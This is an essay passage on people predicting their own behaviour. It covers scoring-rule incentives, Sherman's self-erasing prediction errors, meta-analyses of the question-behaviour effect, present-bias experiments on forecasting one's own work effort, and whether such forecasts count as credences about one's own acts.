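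Even a true guess can differ from what she would have expected without the payment. With no penalty, she would go whenever the trip was worth more than nothing, which has a 30 percent chance. If the penalty is a hundredth as large, she writes 0.299. If it is ten times as large, she writes 0 and never goes. Her guess is true every time, but the larger the stakes, the more the score affects what she does. Someone who wants to learn about her ordinary behaviour should therefore keep the payment small, for the same reason that bets on one's own acts are a poor measure of belief.

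The result also depends on her wanting the same things today and tomorrow. Someone who hopes to train for a marathon, but expects to feel lazier when it is time to run, has a reason to write a higher probability of running than she believes, because a high guess will lower her score further if she skips the run. The errors that Oesterheld and colleagues describe can then occur again.

An agent who can influence the event they forecast may also do harm to improve their score. For instance, an employee who has forecast a late product launch could delay the launch. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) identifies the proper scoring rules that give forecasters no reason to cause such harm. With n forecasters, this protection makes the worst-case cost on the order of n times what it would otherwise be.

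The remedies for steering work badly once the forecaster controls the act. Chan's auditor would need to know how likely the forecaster was to act before she wrote anything, when she may not have decided. If her forecast were conditional on her act, she would have nothing left to forecast. Under Hudson's payment, she would look for whatever act her rival hadn't foreseen, much like Scriven's contrapredictive chooser. If he wrote 0.7, she could write 0, not act, and collect his 49 cents. Under the two-trial penalty of Boeken and colleagues, she could write 0.5, act on one occasion and not on the other, and receive 25 cents every time.

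## What happens when people predict their own behaviour

Psychologists and economists have studied people who, unlike the worker who writes 1/6, don't calculate how their guess will affect what they do. The researchers ask someone what she'll do, wait, and check whether she does it. Some pay nothing for a right answer and test whether the question changes behaviour. Others pay a small bonus for accuracy, mainly to find out how well people know themselves.

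### Sherman's self-erasing errors

The psychologist Steven Sherman published the classic experiments in 1980 as "On the self-erasing nature of errors of prediction". In one, he asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent said yes. When the real request came later, 31 percent of the group agreed, compared with 4 percent of a control group that had made no prediction. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports these figures and tests the same method on elections.

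The forecast of 49 percent was 45 points too high compared with the control group, but 18 points too high compared with what the forecasters went on to do. Making the prediction had removed more than half of the error, which is why Sherman called such errors self-erasing. At least 18 in every 100 forecasters must still have said yes and then refused.

Sherman's other two tasks were singing over the telephone and writing an essay against one's own opinions. People asked to predict their response expected to refuse more often than people who hadn't made a prediction actually did. When they were then asked to do the task, they also refused more often. Predicting therefore seems to move people towards whatever they predicted, rather than simply making them more obliging. It only makes the predicted answer more likely, whereas in the matching game either word is guaranteed to come true if predicted.

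Sherman's explanation was that a person who predicts she will do something imagines herself doing it and connects it with reasons for doing it. When she is later asked to do it, she already has the picture and the reasons in mind.

The first forecast may be so far off partly because the question is hypothetical. Armor and Sackett asked people how well they would do on various tasks in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*. People who expected to do the tasks made very accurate predictions, while those who didn't overestimated their performance, often by a lot, and their predictions had no correlation with how they performed. These were predictions of skill rather than choice, but Sherman's volunteers were also predicting their answer to a request that nobody had yet made.

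### Two telephone experiments on voting

Greenwald's group telephoned students at Ohio State University before the 1984 American presidential election. In the first experiment, during the last two days before the registration deadline, they called 62 students who hadn't registered to vote and asked 32 of them, chosen at random, whether they expected to register. In the second, they called 60 registered students the evening before the election and asked 32 of them whether they expected to vote. They then checked the official rolls. Some students said they had registered or voted elsewhere, which the group couldn't verify. Each range below therefore runs from the figure if none of these students had done so to the figure if all of them had.

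| Act | Predicted it | Did it after predicting | Did it without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting for charity (Sherman) | 49% | 31% | 4% |
| Registering | 69% | 16–41% | 7–33% |
| Voting | 100% | 81–88% | 57–64% |

The difference in registration could easily be due to chance. The difference in voting, about 24 points, narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance but fails a stricter version meant for small samples. The callers also asked everyone who said yes for the most important reason to register or vote, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting from the effect of giving a reason, which on Sherman's account could also influence behaviour.

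Comparing the first column with the others also makes people look like worse forecasters than they may be. A student who thinks she is 85 percent likely to vote should answer yes to a yes-or-no question. If all 32 students thought that, all of them would say yes and about 85 percent would vote, even though nobody had misjudged their chances. Similarly, in the charity experiment, if the 49 percent who said yes each thought they were at least 50 percent likely to agree, the group's average estimate of that likelihood could have been as low as about 25 percent. That is still far above the 4 percent who agreed in the control group, but it is compatible with the 31 percent who agreed after predicting.

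### The size of the effect across many studies

Psychologists now call this the *question-behaviour effect*. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of a group who do something from 50 percent to about 60 percent. Sherman's charity result is equivalent to about 1.3 standard deviations, more than five times the average.

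The effect was larger for easy acts and among students. It was 0.29 for health behaviour and 0.19 for acts that help others, but for risky behaviour it was indistinguishable from zero. Wood and colleagues also looked for evidence of the mechanisms psychologists have proposed and found little. One proposal is that people imagine doing the act, which is close to Sherman's explanation. Another is that they feel uncomfortable when what they do conflicts with what they said.

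Other reviews give smaller numbers. Wilding, Conner and colleagues combined 96 studies in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* and found an effect of 0.14, which would raise a rate of 50 percent to about 56. The result depended significantly on how well each study guarded against bias. A pool of 43 comparisons with health outcomes, covering 104,388 people, gives an effect of only 0.06, which would raise a rate of 50 percent to between 52 and 53. That pool also shows signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Its better-designed studies still show a small effect, but two large trials with registered plans, one on bowel cancer screening and one on organ donation, found no evidence of an effect.

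For health behaviour, then, the best estimate is probably a few percentage points, and Sherman's 27 points are exceptional. But these averages don't measure the response function. They compare people who answered a question with people who didn't, while the response function compares what someone does after one guess with what she does after another. Suppose half of a group writes yes and half writes no. If writing yes raises the chance of acting from 50 to 60 percent, and writing no lowers it from 50 to 40, every guess has changed its author's chance of acting, but the average is still 50 percent. An experiment could therefore find no effect of asking even though the answers had an effect.

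An experimenter also can't just compare people who predicted yes with people who predicted no, since the two groups probably differed to begin with. The experimenter could assign the predictions at random, but then they would no longer be people's own predictions.

### Augenblick and Rabin: predicting how much one will work

Economists became interested in self-prediction through *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Someone with this bias signs up on Monday for a lot of dull work on Friday, then wants to do less when Friday comes. The bias is measured by β, the weight a person gives to something later compared with the same thing now, apart from any steady discount for delay. A β of 1 means no present bias.

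In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) followed 100 participants for seven weeks. Participants chose how many unpleasant transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on later dates, at a range of wages. They also predicted how many they would choose to do when a later date arrived. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83.

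Their predictions hardly allowed for this present bias. The estimates imply that they anticipated at most 24 percent of it. Suppose someone would sign up for 100 tasks next week but would choose only 89 when the day came. If she anticipated a quarter of the difference, she would predict about 97. How participants felt when asked also affected what they expected to want later. They wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when asked just after a session of work than when asked before it, even though the work they were asked about was the same.

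The experiment paid participants a bonus for accurate predictions and, before their final choice, reminded them what they had predicted. Participants could therefore have changed their choices to match their predictions and earn the bonus. But a 2016 version of Fedyk's *Asymmetric Naïveté* reports that varying the size of the bonus made no substantial difference to predictions or choices.

### Fedyk: better forecasts of other people

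Fedyk describes two problems with paying people to predict their own behaviour. A participant may change what she does to match her prediction. If she foresees this, she may also make an ambitious prediction to give her future self a reason to work. To limit both problems, Fedyk kept the bonus to between 10 and 40 cents per correct prediction and paid it to only half of the participants.

The experiment ran for four weeks at Harvard. Participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of work when the work was immediate than when they decided in advance. They predicted almost no such difference in their own choices, but those who predicted other participants' choices expected a difference of about 1.4 rounds. The results were similar with and without the bonus, and across bonus sizes. This suggests that the bonus didn't distort the predictions, though it evidently didn't make them more accurate either.

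A classroom survey showed the same pattern without any payment. Students in San Francisco had to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor by 2 April 2016. In January, they predicted that they would send it 22 days before the deadline on average, and that their classmates would send it 9 days before. They actually sent it 7 days before the deadline on average.

In the published version of the paper, Fedyk (2025) estimates an actual β of 0.82. Participants expected other people's β to be 0.87 and their own to be 1.03. Hájek may well be right, in his reply to Price, that a chooser usually has more evidence about herself than anyone else does, but these participants knew little about the strangers and still predicted them more accurately than themselves.

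People may predict their own behaviour better when the act is sooner. In a three-day online experiment, participants typed out strings of characters and predicted the choices they would make the next day about how many of these tasks to do. A participant won 20 pence if one of her 15 predictions, picked at random, was within two tasks of her actual choice. The experimenters kept the prize small because a larger one could have made the predictions a way of committing to work. About 87 percent of predictions were within two tasks. After exclusions for missing or inconsistent answers, 80 people remained in the main analysis. They chose about 4.2 more tasks for a later day than for the same day, and had predicted a difference of about 3.1. The shorter gap between prediction and choice is one possible reason they foresaw so much more of their bias than Augenblick and Rabin's participants did.

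### A guess given as a probability

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2019), in *Learning about One's Self*, asked 187 participants to predict their own work by giving probabilities instead of a number of tasks. On each of two dates, participants could do up to 40 screens of dull work, such as counting zeros in tables of ones and zeros. Finishing at least 20 screens counted as high effort. Participants gave their probabilities about five days before each date.

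Before the first work date, participants put their chance of making a high effort on the second date at 61.4 percent on average. After the first date, that average fell to 53.7 percent. On the second date, 43.6 percent made a high effort.

Participants had learned about as much from experience as they should have. Of those who worked hard the first time, 73.3 percent worked hard the second time, compared with 9 percent of the others. Someone who starts with a forecast of 61.4 percent and applies Bayes' theorem to those frequencies should revise it to about 85 percent after a high effort and about 17 percent after a low one. Across the whole group, these revised forecasts average about 54 percent, almost exactly what participants said. Their second forecasts were still too high, mainly because they had started too high.

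However, their forecasts improved eight times as much as their original answers implied they would. They had misjudged how well their past behaviour would predict their later behaviour, and could have avoided this mistake only by knowing themselves better at the start.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann suggest that asking for probabilities may explain why their participants seemed only partly naive, while Augenblick and Rabin's seemed almost completely so. People can't express doubt when they have to answer with a single number or a yes or no. If everyone thinks a high effort is 61 percent likely but must name the likelier outcome, everyone names a high effort.

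### Does the guess work as a commitment?

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann also tested whether people used their forecasts to commit themselves to working. After participants had stated their probabilities, a random draw decided whether the forecast would affect their pay. If they had stated high probabilities to give themselves a reason to work, those whose forecast counted should have worked harder than the others, but they didn't.

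This is better evidence than a comparison of predictions with choices, because the two groups differed only by chance. But everyone in the experiment made a forecast, so it doesn't show what would have happened without one. The comparisons between larger and smaller bonuses don't show this either, because stating a prediction may have changed how hard people worked equally in every group, as it changed what Sherman's volunteers did. The paid experiments test whether the money makes people stick to their guess. The effect of being asked to predict is the subject of the question-behaviour experiments.

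The amount at stake was also small. In the matching game, a player gives up $10 if she presses the wrong button, and pressing the right one takes no effort. In Fedyk's experiment, a participant gave up at most 40 cents for a wrong prediction and might have had to do extra rounds of tedious work to avoid losing that money, so it isn't surprising that few did the extra work. A large enough payment would surely change some choices, since ordinary wages do.

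To use a prediction as a commitment, a person also has to know that she needs one. Fedyk points out that someone who expects to work hard anyway sees no reason to write an ambitious guess for the extra incentive. The would-be marathon runner in the last section, who expected to feel lazier later, had a reason to exaggerate. Most of these participants didn't expect to feel lazier, so their high forecasts were probably sincere.

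### Were these act credences?

People can put numbers on their future acts, and in Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment they revised those numbers sensibly. This doesn't refute the strong thesis that a chooser has no credence about the choice she is making, because the participants were forecasting what they would choose days later, and Levi allowed such forecasts. A defender of his view would say that the participants had an ordinary credence before the work date and lost it when they started to decide.

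The voters are a closer case because some may have been making up their minds during the phone call. When a student said she didn't know, the caller pressed her to predict anyway. Most students answered readily, and all 32 said they would vote. Liu and Price could interpret those answers as announcements of a decision, while Hájek could interpret them as forecasts from people who nearly always vote. The experiment can't distinguish between these interpretations, because students would have given the same one-word answer either way.

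To test the strong thesis, an experimenter would have to ask people who were still undecided how likely they were to choose an option, then compare their answers with what they chose a few moments later. Even accurate answers wouldn't convince Levi, who could say that the question had interrupted their deliberation. But accurate answers would at least show that people can make such forecasts when asked, and how much the forecasts depend on their past choices.

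### Games that reward a false guess

All of the paid experiments rewarded people for predicting their own behaviour correctly, as the matching game does. None rewarded people for doing the opposite of what they had predicted, so they provide no direct evidence about the contrary game. That game would be easy to run with two buttons and the original payments of $10 and $15. It could show whether players realise that they can write LEFT while fully expecting to press RIGHT. Some might feel bound by the word they had written and lose $5 by matching it. With the payments in plain view, most would probably get the $15, but that is a guess.

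An experimenter could check this by asking the player for a second, private forecast after she has written her word. If she writes LEFT, privately forecasts RIGHT and presses RIGHT, she wrote something different from what she expected to do. The private forecast should be unpaid, since paying for it would add a matching game to the experiment.

The player who switches at 0.5 is harder to study, because a single choice can't show whether a guess of 0.5 was accurate. An experimenter would need many rounds in which the player wrote the same number, and the player might change her habits as she learned how the game worked. The experiments on unpleasant work were simpler because they compared a group's average forecast with what the group did.
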